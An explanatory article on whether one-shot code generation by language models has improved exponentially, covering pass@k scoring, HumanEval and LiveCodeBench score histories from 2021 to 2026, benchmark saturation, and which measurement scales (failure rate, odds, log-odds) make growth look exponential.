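# Has One-Shot Code Generation by AI Models Improved Exponentially? The Evidence and How to Measure It

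## What is one-shot code generation, and how is it scored?

In one-shot code generation, an AI model writes a computer program in a single attempt. The model receives one request, usually a short description of what the program should do, and submits one program without running it first or being told what went wrong. These models are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what text comes next. They can write programs because programs are also text. In 2021 they failed most short programming problems on the first attempt, and by 2026 the best of them solve nearly all the problems in the older test sets. Whether this improvement is exponential, as people often say, depends on what you measure.

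### One request, one program

Researchers have several names for one-shot code generation. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, call it single-pass generation. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on measuring coding agents, calls it "completion-based" generation, in which the model produces a program from a prompt and retains nothing between calls. In agentic coding, by contrast, the model works in a loop. It reads the task, runs code, looks at the results and revises, repeating these steps until it ends the task itself or reaches a set limit. In *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for a business programming language, an agent gets up to 50 turns and 15 minutes per task, and it sees compiler errors and test results as it works.

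Mixing single-turn and agent scores would ruin any comparison over time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports results on an office software exam whose tasks the models solve by writing code. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% as an agent, 32.6 points more than in a single turn, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0%, a gain of 16.4 points. Subtracting those gains gives nearly equal single-turn scores of 36.2% and 36.6%, although the agent scores were almost 16 points apart. The agents also had more tools and an hour per task, so feedback alone may not explain the gains. The feedback loop also doesn't always help. On 17 engineering simulation tasks, Hamdi and colleagues found that agents solved some tasks that no single pass had solved, but they also recorded regressions.

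Scores also depend on how many programs the model generates for each problem and how those programs are judged. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same request can yield a different program every time. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code (not the coding agent to which OpenAI gave the same name in 2025). A version with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample each. When they drew 100 samples per problem and submitted the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. When they counted a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passed the tests, the figure was 77.5%.

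*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built on this idea. AlphaCode generated a large set of programs for each contest problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest. It solved 34.2% of the problems, far more than earlier systems had on similar problems. But that score doesn't belong on a chart of one-shot scores, because AlphaCode filtered its programs and had up to ten tries at each problem.

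The word "one-shot" also has an older meaning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, a one-shot prompt contains one worked example before the real request, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Much of the literature on code follows that usage. For example, *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes its results as zero-shot because the prompt contains no example, even though a score from a single sample is one-shot in the sense of one attempt. Here, "one-shot" refers only to the number of attempts, which is separate from the number of examples in the prompt.

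### From description to verdict

Chen and colleagues wrote their own set of test problems, called HumanEval, and printed eight random attempts by Codex at one of them. In this problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function called `is_prime`, a description of what it should do (return true for a prime number and false for any other), and seven examples. In three of these, 101 should give True, and 4 and 1 should give False.

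The model continues the text by writing the body of the function. Three of the eight attempts were the same four-line program, which tries every number from 2 up to n − 1 as a divisor and returns False if one divides n evenly and True if none does.

The harness is the software that prompts the model, extracts its code and runs the tests. It then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody has checked the code and it might do damage. Each test calls the function with inputs for which the correct answer is known. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, reproduces two tests from another HumanEval problem, which asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Both tests use the same six numbers. The correct answer is True with a threshold of 0.3 and False with a threshold of 0.05. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the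 benchmark's own harness, records each program as passed, timed out or failed.

The four-line prime checker fails. When n is 1, there are no divisors to try, so the loop never runs and the function returns True. But 1 is not prime, and the description listed that case. The program is correct for every whole number from 2 upwards, but it gets no credit because a program must pass all the tests. Of the other five attempts, three passed, one had the same bug in longer code, and one was only a note to implement the function later.

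Evaluators run the code instead of comparing it with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues tried a standard measure of textual similarity and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

The usual one-shot score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single submitted program passes all the tests. It is a special case of pass@k, in which the model writes k programs per problem and the problem counts as solved if at least one passes. Chen and colleagues adopted pass@k from *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a study of turning pseudocode into working programs.

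A single draw is partly luck, so evaluators take more samples than they need. They draw n programs for each problem, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n without putting any back, are all failures, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one of them works.

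For a problem with n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 are correct, the fraction for k = 1 is C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.3. This equals c/n, the plain success rate. For k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to choose five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose any five programs. The fraction is 21/252, or about 0.083, so pass@5 is about 0.917, compared with a pass@1 of 0.3 for the same ten programs.

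The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. If p is the model's real chance of success on a problem, any k of the n programs are k independent attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1−p)^k. The fraction in the formula is an average over every such group of k. A simpler calculation uses the success rate of 0.3 to get 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, but Chen and colleagues show that this method gives results that are too low on average. It treats the five programs as draws with replacement from the ten, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

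Even a well-estimated pass@1 is an average, and it can differ greatly from the success rate on any one problem. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that a single Codex sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average 36%. Hamdi and colleagues therefore add a stricter measure, the chance that every one of several attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in three of five trials scores 60% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@3, but has only a 10% chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts.

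### HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench

HumanEval has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Researchers at OpenAI wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problems. The problems cover language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and some resemble easy job interview questions.

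*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 problems, each with a short description, a solution averaging about seven lines, and three tests. The prompt normally shows the model all three tests. The paper's headline score of 59.6% counts a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed. Only 15 to 17% of individual samples passed, whether the prompt showed one, two or three tests. A trend line that compared 59.6% with today's pass@1 scores would therefore start three to four times too high.

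*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests models on programming contest problems. The original set has 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with about 17 tests each. Each problem has its contest date attached, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the latest release as of July 2026 has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Jain and colleagues compute pass@1 from ten samples per problem. Only the code generation part of the benchmark supplies one-shot scores, because the self-repair part shows the model its error and gives it a second try. That second try raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on the medium problems from 24.5% to 36.9%.

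### One attempt, varying amounts of work

In 2021, a model given a HumanEval problem began writing the function immediately. Newer models are often reasoning models, which first generate text that works through the problem, sometimes at great length, and then give an answer. GPT-4-Turbo showed an early form of this. Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that it put 19.5 times as much comment text into its programs as GPT-4 did, including comments that planned the solution before the code began.

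Some models now use thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a set of independent runs of the benchmark, lists the average for each model. GPT-4o used 825 tokens and took about four seconds. Claude Opus 4.5 used 1,530 with its thinking mode off and 13,470 with it on, nearly nine times as many, and its score rose from 75.0% to 83.7%. DeepSeek V4 used about 28,000 and took almost twelve minutes.

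All of these count as one-shot, because the model still submits one program without having run it. But the amount of computation in one attempt is no longer fixed, and some of the rise in pass@1 over the years may come from using more of it.

### What "exponential" would mean

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. In symbols, x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value and T is the constant doubling time. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, such growth is a straight line. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech the word has come to mean "fast". A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. A score that goes from 10 to 40 to 70 in three years grows quickly, but its growth is linear.

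So a claim of exponential growth is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity multiplies and how the equal periods are measured. The quantity could be pass@1, the share of problems a model still fails, or the difficulty of the hardest problems it can solve, and these may follow different curves. The periods could be measured in calendar time, model generations, or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model).

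Whether improvement looks exponential can depend on whether it is plotted against compute or time. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used an approximate power law in which the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, equals α·C^(−b), where C is compute and α and b are constants. This average falls towards zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of curve but adds a constant for errors that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI's curve is not exponential in compute, because each halving of the average takes several times as much additional compute as the one before. But if developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, C^(−b) also shrinks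 by a constant factor every year, so the average declines exponentially over time.

Release date is the sensible default to plot progress against, because it is public for practically every model. Model generations are a poor unit, since developers decide for themselves what deserves a new number, and nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Compute would suit a study of what causes the progress, but developers seldom publish it for their current models. The question is then whether a stated measure of what the best models can do in one attempt has multiplied by roughly the same factor each year since 2021.

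## How have scores changed from GPT-3 to the models of 2026?

HumanEval has the longest record of one-shot scores. In July 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that, with one sample per problem, GPT-3 solved none of its 164 problems and Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, solved 11.4%. Four years later, several models scored above 95%, and developers were mostly reporting scores on other benchmarks.

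### HumanEval since 2021

Nobody has run all of these models under the same conditions, so the series combines results from different test conditions. OpenAI published its early scores in the Codex paper and the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, and its later ones in *simple-evals*, a small public library of test code that it stopped updating in July 2025. The GPT-5 scores come from *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025), which compares five ways of prompting each model.

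| Model | Released | Pass@1 | Measured by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Chen and colleagues | Model continues the function from its first line and description |
| Codex | July 2021 | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues | Same |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 48.1% | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | No worked example in the prompt |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 67.0% | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Same; base model |
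| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 83.7% | *simple-evals* | Chat model, simple instructions, no worked example |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 91.0% | *simple-evals* | Same |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 92.4% | *simple-evals* | Reasoning model |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 97.6% | *simple-evals* | Reasoning model, high effort |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 99.3% | *simple-evals* | Reasoning model, high effort, no tools |
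| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 94.5–96.3% | *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* | Five prompting methods |

The score rose by 62 points in the 34 months from Codex to GPT-4o. Over the following year it rose by another 8, out of a possible 9.

The least reliable comparison is between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, where the score rises by almost 17 points in eight months. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in its base form, before the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, whereas the GPT-4 Turbo score comes from a chat model that received instructions. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change of method. Comparisons within *simple-evals* are more reliable, and they show small gains. Later versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.6% in January 2024 and 88.2% in April. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement of 13 May, described GPT-4o as matching GPT-4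 Turbo on code, which is consistent with a lead of fewer than five problems. The August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored 90.2%.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also lists a score of 65.8% for CodeT, a method that has GPT-3.5 write many programs and tests, runs the programs against the tests, and uses the results to pick one program. CodeT's score is nearly 18 points higher than GPT-3.5's score with one attempt and, like AlphaCode's, doesn't belong in a one-shot series.

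HumanEval does not rank the top-scoring models in a sensible order. The reasoning model o3 came out in April 2025 and scored 87.4%, slightly less than GPT-4 Turbo had a year earlier. The smaller o4-mini, released on the same day, has the highest score in the table. GPT-5 solved between 155 and 158 of the 164 problems, depending on the prompt, which would put it behind o4-mini too. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so differences at this level depend on how a model handles a handful of problems.

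The newest score on these problems is from June 2026. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compares language models on 16 benchmarks, including HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval translated into several programming languages. The best single model scored 97.4% in Python. The best scores in the other four languages ranged from 91.3% for Go to 95.9% for Java.

Official HumanEval scores for the flagship models of 2026 are hard to find because developers now advertise other results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review from October, collects the scores that developers reported for major models released since January 2025. For the 2026 flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it lists scores on SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which all test agentic coding. It does list a one-shot score of 80.0% on LiveCodeBench for the largest version of Gemma 4, a family of smaller open models from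 Google.

### LiveCodeBench from 2024 to 2026

When HumanEval scores were close to the maximum, LiveCodeBench scores still had plenty of room to rise. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 90.2% on HumanEval but 43.4% on LiveCodeBench in Vals AI's runs. From GPT-4o to o3, the HumanEval score fell by about 3 points, while the LiveCodeBench score nearly doubled to 83.9%.

Reports of LiveCodeBench scores should state the version, because the benchmark keeps changing. Version 6 added 175 problems to version 5, and according to *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), 80 of those are hard and only 43 are easy. Additions like these can lower the score of an unchanged model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the same 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia scores 74.3% on version 5 and 71.1% on version 6.

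Even "version 6" can mean two different sets of problems. Vals AI describes it as the whole collection of more than 1,000 problems, while the successor paper, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses only the 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. The paper averages eight attempts per problem for its own model but uses official scores for the other models where these exist. The table lists the two sets separately. Release dates for the newer models come from the lists in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) and *PainterBench* (2026).

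| Model | Released | Score | Measured by | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 49.6% | Vals AI | Version 6, over 1,000 problems |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 43.4% | Vals AI | Same |
| o1 | December 2024 | 50.3% | Vals AI | Same |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 71.5% | Vals AI | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 79.2% | Vals AI | Same |
| o3 | April 2025 | 83.9% | Vals AI | Same |
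| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 86.6% | Vals AI | Same |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 86.4% | Vals AI | Same |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 88.5% | Vals AI | Same |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.8% | Vals AI | Same |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By 1 September 2026 | 90.5% | Vals AI | Same |
| o4-mini (high effort) | April 2025 | 80.2% | Yang and colleagues | Version 6, 454 problems |
| GPT-OSS-120B (high effort) | August 2025 | 87.0% | Yang and colleagues | Same |
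| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 90.7% | Yang and colleagues | Same; official score or the paper's own run |

In the Vals AI runs, the best score rose from 49.6% in October 2024 to 83.9% in April 2025, a gain of 34 points in six months. In the nine months after November 2025, it rose about 4 points, from 86.6% to 90.5%.

Gemini 3 Pro appears in both parts of the table, and its two scores are also about 4 points apart. For this model, the choice of problems and settings therefore makes as much difference as nine months of progress at the top. Neither source consistently gives higher scores. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 83.2% at Vals AI and 87.0% in the Nvidia comparison, but o4-mini did better at Vals AI, with 82.2%. Comparing the 90.7% for late 2025 with the 90.5% for September 2026 would make the frontier appear to have gone slightly backwards.

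A gain of 4 points in nine months could mean that the models were improving more slowly or that the benchmark could no longer measure much improvement. Vals AI calls the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models. The clustering of top scores supports that. Of the 143 models on its list, 36 models from at least nine developers scored between 85% and 90.5%. OpenAI's main models went from 85.9% for GPT-5 to 85.3% for GPT-5.5 and 82.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol while improving on other tests. Yang and colleagues got 87.2% with a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. That is less than 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, although the two models are far apart on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder set of contest problems.

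But Vals AI also notes that models are nearly perfect on the easy problems and struggle on the hard ones, so at least some of the missing 10% may be problems the models really can't solve. The overall score doesn't distinguish these from problems with bad tests. The results also don't cover the next generation of models, since GPT-6 Astra came out on 4 September 2026, three days after the last update.

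### Old and new models in the same setup

The cleanest way to compare generations is to give old and new models the same problems in the same harness. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) did this with three successive versions from each of seven model families: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. It tested 32 models in total, including smaller variants of some flagships.

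The test was CWEval, a set of 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model gets part of a source file, with the libraries it may use, the first line of a function and a comment on what the function should do, and it writes the rest. One set of tests then checks that the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit a typical security weakness, such as a file name that leads to a folder the program shouldn't touch. The prompts don't mention security. Each model made 100 independent attempts at each task, for a total of 380,800 programs across all models.

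Google's models had the largest rise in working code. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, passed the functional tests in 69% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, passed in 94%. In most of the other families, the first version already scored high and later versions improved only moderately. This is partly because some families' first models in the study were recent. Moonshot's and MiniMax's came out in November and December 2025, so those families had little room to improve and only about half a year to do so.

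Security also improved, and the models still had room to improve there. The share of Google's programs that both worked and resisted the attack rose from about 38% to 66%. The share of OpenAI's programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% to 13% by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that drop came from better security, because GPT-4o already wrote working code most of the time. The curve for the same programs is therefore fairly flat if "solved" only means that the code works, but steep if the code must also resist an attack.

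There are two reasons to treat the Google figure with care. CWEval is older than most of the models in the study, so its tasks may have been in their training data. Santos de Moura and colleagues also reused published results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which were obtained with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The newer proprietary models could use up to 65,536, because reasoning models use many tokens before they answer. The rise from 69% to 94% therefore compares a model that answers immediately with one that reasons first.

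Other studies cover fewer models. *TREAT* (2025) used Python and Java problems from GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, two programming practice websites. The problems aren't especially hard. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 76.8%, and GPT-5, from August, scored 89.9%, a gain of 13 points in four months.

The gap between two generations can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 68.3% and 95.7% on HumanEval across the five prompting methods. The worst results of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 are 26 points apart, while their best results differ by 0.6 points, which is one problem. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on 218 functions from real software projects and similarly found that the newer model gained less from elaborate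 prompts and sometimes did worse with them.

The most recent comparison also has the smallest test set, the 17 engineering simulation tasks of Hamdi and colleagues. With five attempts at each task and no feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 58 of 85 attempts (68.2%) and GPT-6 Astra in 70 (82.4%). The two models came out eight weeks apart. With so few tasks, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the gap, but a 14-point gain in the summer of 2026 suggests that one-shot coding was still improving after LiveCodeBench scores went flat.

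### Full benchmarks and their replacements

HumanEval scores rose steeply until about May 2024 and have been nearly flat since. LiveCodeBench scores rose fastest in late 2024 and early 2025, after HumanEval had levelled off, and then flattened during 2025.

The slow start that should come before the steep part is harder to see. HumanEval has one score of zero, and the Vals AI list has hardly any models from before 2024, probably because people tend to publish a benchmark when models are starting to solve some of its problems. The clearest example of a slow start is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which also has results on LeetCode problems, sorted by difficulty. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the number solved went from 12 to 31 out of 41 easy problems, from 8 to 21 out of 80 medium ones, and from 0 to 3 out of 45 hard ones. That is a gain of 46 percentage points on the easy problems, 16 on the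 medium ones, and 7 on the hard ones, where progress looks like a slow start.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes this pattern across many benchmarks. He defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that scores from the same period hardly differ, and he puts the danger zone above 90%. Researchers then switch to harder tests, usually within months, and he calls the changing set of tests a "moving battery". His data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, but only 42% of the possible scores exist, because nobody runs the old tests on the new models and the new tests didn't exist when the old models came out.

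Scores on the replacement benchmarks start low again. In a single comparison, *The Capability Frontier* reports a best score of 97.4% on HumanEval-X in Python but 35.8% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks require a program to combine many existing software libraries. On *DevBench* (2026), a one-attempt code completion test in six programming languages, the leading models score between 40% and 44%, and the smallest open model scores 18%.

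LeetCode's easy, medium and hard problems may measure the same ability at increasing difficulty, so low scores on the harder ones could be the early part of the next curve. That's doubtful for DevBench's low scores. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that Meta released in April 2025, scored 35.8% on DevBench and beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a year newer. On LiveCodeBench, Vals AI measured 47.3% for the Llama model and 82.1% for Claude. Because the order of the two models is reversed despite that 35-point gap, DevBench must also measure something else, perhaps how well a model fits its code into an unfinished file, and its scores can't simply continue the LiveCodeBench series.

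## Can a percentage score grow exponentially, and on which scale should growth be read?

A pass@1 score can grow exponentially only for a short time, because it cannot exceed 100%. From Codex in July 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the HumanEval score rose from 28.8% to 67.0%, a rate equivalent to doubling about every 16 months. At that rate, it would have reached 100% around the end of 2023 and 121% in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. A rising score must eventually flatten however fast the models improve, so flattening alone is not evidence that their improvement has slowed.

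In *more on progress in image recognition*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) retracted an earlier claim that progress in image recognition was slowing down. That claim was based on accuracy gaining fewer percentage points than before. The later post instead measured progress by the negative logarithm of the error rate. On that scale, errors that shrink by the same factor every year appear as a straight line.

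### Failure rate, odds and logarithms

The simplest alternative to the score is the failure rate. Raising the score from 80% to 90% halves the failure rate, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. The failure rate can keep halving forever, and if each halving takes the same time, the decline is exponential. But the failure rate is a poor measure when scores are low. A model that improves from 1% to 10% solves ten times as many problems, while its failure rate falls only from 99% to 90%.

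Odds can be used to measure growth at both low and high scores. They are the success rate divided by the failure rate, p/(1−p), and have no upper limit. A score of 50% has odds of 1, 80% has odds of 4, and 99% has odds of 99. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes numbered levels of AI autonomy on a measure between 0 and 1, offers two definitions of exponential progress, in which each level either multiplies the odds or divides the shortfall from 1 by a fixed factor. Starting from 50%, multiplying the odds by e (about 2.72) gives 73%, while dividing the shortfall by e gives 82%.

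Suppose the odds start at o₀ and double every T months, so that odds(t) = o₀ · 2^(t/T). Taking natural logarithms gives

ln odds(t) = a + bt, with a = ln o₀ and b = (ln 2)/T.

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore rises in a straight line. Turning the odds back into a score with p = odds/(1 + odds) gives

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)).

This is the formula for a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling, here 100%. Saying that a score follows a logistic curve is the same as saying that its odds grow exponentially, or that its log-odds rise in a straight line.

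If the odds double every year from 1/16 to 16, for example, the score goes from 5.9% to 11.1%, 20%, 33.3%, 50%, 66.7%, 80%, 88.9% and 94.1%. In the first year the score nearly doubles. In each of the two middle years it gains about 17 points, which looks linear, and in the last year the failure rate nearly halves.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* uses another scale, the negative logarithm of the pass rate, −ln p. It is 4.6 for a score of 1%, 0.69 for 50% and 0 for 100%, so it falls as models improve, whereas srconstantin's measure, which takes the logarithm of the error rate, rises. For pass rates near 100%, −ln p is almost equal to the failure rate. For example, at a pass rate of 90%, the failure rate is 0.1 and −ln p is 0.105.

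### Codex, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on four scales

Three HumanEval scores show how much the choice of scale matters. Search Engine Journal reported the 90.2% for GPT-4o at launch. *simple-evals* lists 91.0% for the same version, which would barely change the results. The last two columns show how long the score and the odds took to double, and how long the failure rate and −ln p took to halve.

| Scale | Codex, July 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Pace over the first 20 months | Pace over the next 14 months |
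|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28.8% | 67.0% | 90.2% | 16 months | 33 months |
| Failure rate | 71.2% | 33.0% | 9.8% | 18 months | 8 months |
| −ln p | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Odds | 0.40 | 2.03 | 9.20 | 8.6 months | 6.4 months |

The score's exponential growth rate halved from the first period to the second, while the failure rate's proportional rate of decline more than doubled. The odds came closest to steady exponential growth, though their growth sped up somewhat. In percentage points, growth was nearly linear, at 1.9 points a month and then 1.7.

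The odds look steadier because they reflect both increases in the score and decreases in the failure rate. They are the score divided by the failure rate, so each doubling of the score or halving of the failure rate doubles the odds. In the first period, the score doubled 1.2 times and the failure rate halved 1.1 times, so the odds doubled 2.3 times. In the second, the score doubled 0.4 times and the failure rate halved 1.8 times, so the odds doubled 2.2 times.

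The acceleration in the odds is too small to mean much. If GPT-4 had solved eight more of the 164 problems, for a score of 72%, the odds would have doubled every 7.5 months throughout. OpenAI also tested the two models in different forms, GPT-4 as a base model and GPT-4o as a chat model.

The odds also do not grow steadily on every benchmark. In Vals AI's runs of LiveCodeBench, the odds of the best score doubled about every two and a half months between October 2024 and April 2025. From November 2025 to September 2026, they grew at a rate that would double them in about 16 months.

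The odds are also very sensitive to small changes in scores near 0% and 100%. A model that solves 162 of the 164 HumanEval problems has odds of 81, and solving one more raises them to 163. At high reasoning effort, o3 and o4-mini scored 88.4% and 99.3% in *simple-evals*, so an 11-point gap in score became a roughly 19-fold gap in odds. GPT-3's score of 0% gives odds of zero, which have no logarithm. Chen and colleagues describe the GPT models' scores as near 0%. If GPT-3's true figure was 0.1%, the odds grew about 400-fold from GPT-3 to Codex, and if it was 0.01%, about 4,000-fold. Because the result depends so heavily on that unknown figure, a calculation of the doubling time has to leave GPT-3 out.

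### Where a scale gets its meaning

A claim of exponential growth is informative about the models only if the units are chosen independently of the growth curve, because any score that keeps rising is exponential on some scale. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 40% in one year and to 70% in the next. If 10% is labeled "level 1", 40% "level 2" and 70% "level 4", the level doubles every year. Any rising series can be made exponential in this way by labeling each score 2^t, where t is the date when the best models reached it, so picking the scale that gives the straightest line can't show that growth is exponential.

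The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several types of measurement scale in 1946, and several recent papers apply his distinctions to AI. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains the types by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, such as a league table, the numbers can change in any way that keeps the order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is arbitrary. Saying that a quantity has doubled makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as length, which has a true zero. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius seem to double each time, but in Fahrenheit they are 50, 68 and 104.

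Pass@1 is a ratio scale for counting solved problems, because a model with 60% on HumanEval solves twice as many as a model with 30%, but it is only an ordinal scale for coding ability. Adding 100 problems that both models can solve would raise their scores to 75% and 56%, and the first model would no longer look twice as good even though neither had changed. The LessWrong post *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* advises readers to treat benchmarks that mix many kinds of task as loose orderings and not to extend their trendlines. HumanEval is less mixed, since it consists entirely of short Python functions, but its balance of easy and hard problems still depends on which ones its writers happened to write.

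The best argument for log-odds is that equal steps on that scale can correspond to equal steps in difficulty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's score on a benchmark is a logistic function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α depends on how widely the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. The log-odds of the score are then α(C − D), so if capability and difficulty both rise by one unit, the score stays the same.

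This gives the steps a meaning, but the scale still has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues point out that their model fits the data equally well if all the capabilities and difficulties shift by the same amount, or if they all stretch by the same factor and α shrinks to match. They set the zero and the unit by convention, using one benchmark as the reference. On such a scale, we can say that capability rose steadily, but not that it doubled. The doubling time of the odds also depends on α, so the same improvement in the models can double the odds faster on one benchmark than on another.

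*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a more basic disagreement among specialists in testing about whether log-odds are a proper scale. Some hold that they are, because a statement about twice the odds has a definite meaning. Others answer that any transformation that preserves the order of the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model, so the usual scale is only a convenient choice.

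*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* adds that size and time do have clear scales. Two hours of work are twice as much as one, whatever curve the models follow, and the same is true of the cost of having a person do the work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes defining AI scales by familiar human reference points, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define a temperature scale. If researchers rate problems by how long they take a skilled person, they can test the claim that models now solve problems twice as long.

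Changing to such a scale can also turn linear growth into exponential growth. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of the best models has risen linearly, but that the same progress is exponential when converted into a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

### All-or-nothing grading and sudden jumps

HumanEval gives no credit for a program that is almost right, and this affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a program takes 100 steps to write, and every step must be correct. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

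Now suppose the model's error rate per step starts at 8% and halves every year. Its success rate on the whole program starts at 0.02% and rises to 1.7%, 13%, 37%, 61% and 78% over the next five years. Although the improvement per step is regular, someone who sees only whole programs will see almost no progress for a year, then a steep climb, and then a slowdown.

This calculation is central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small language models and seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps often come from the metric. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability about p^L, which can rise sharply while p improves smoothly. They acknowledge in a footnote that the errors aren't independent,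 but the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

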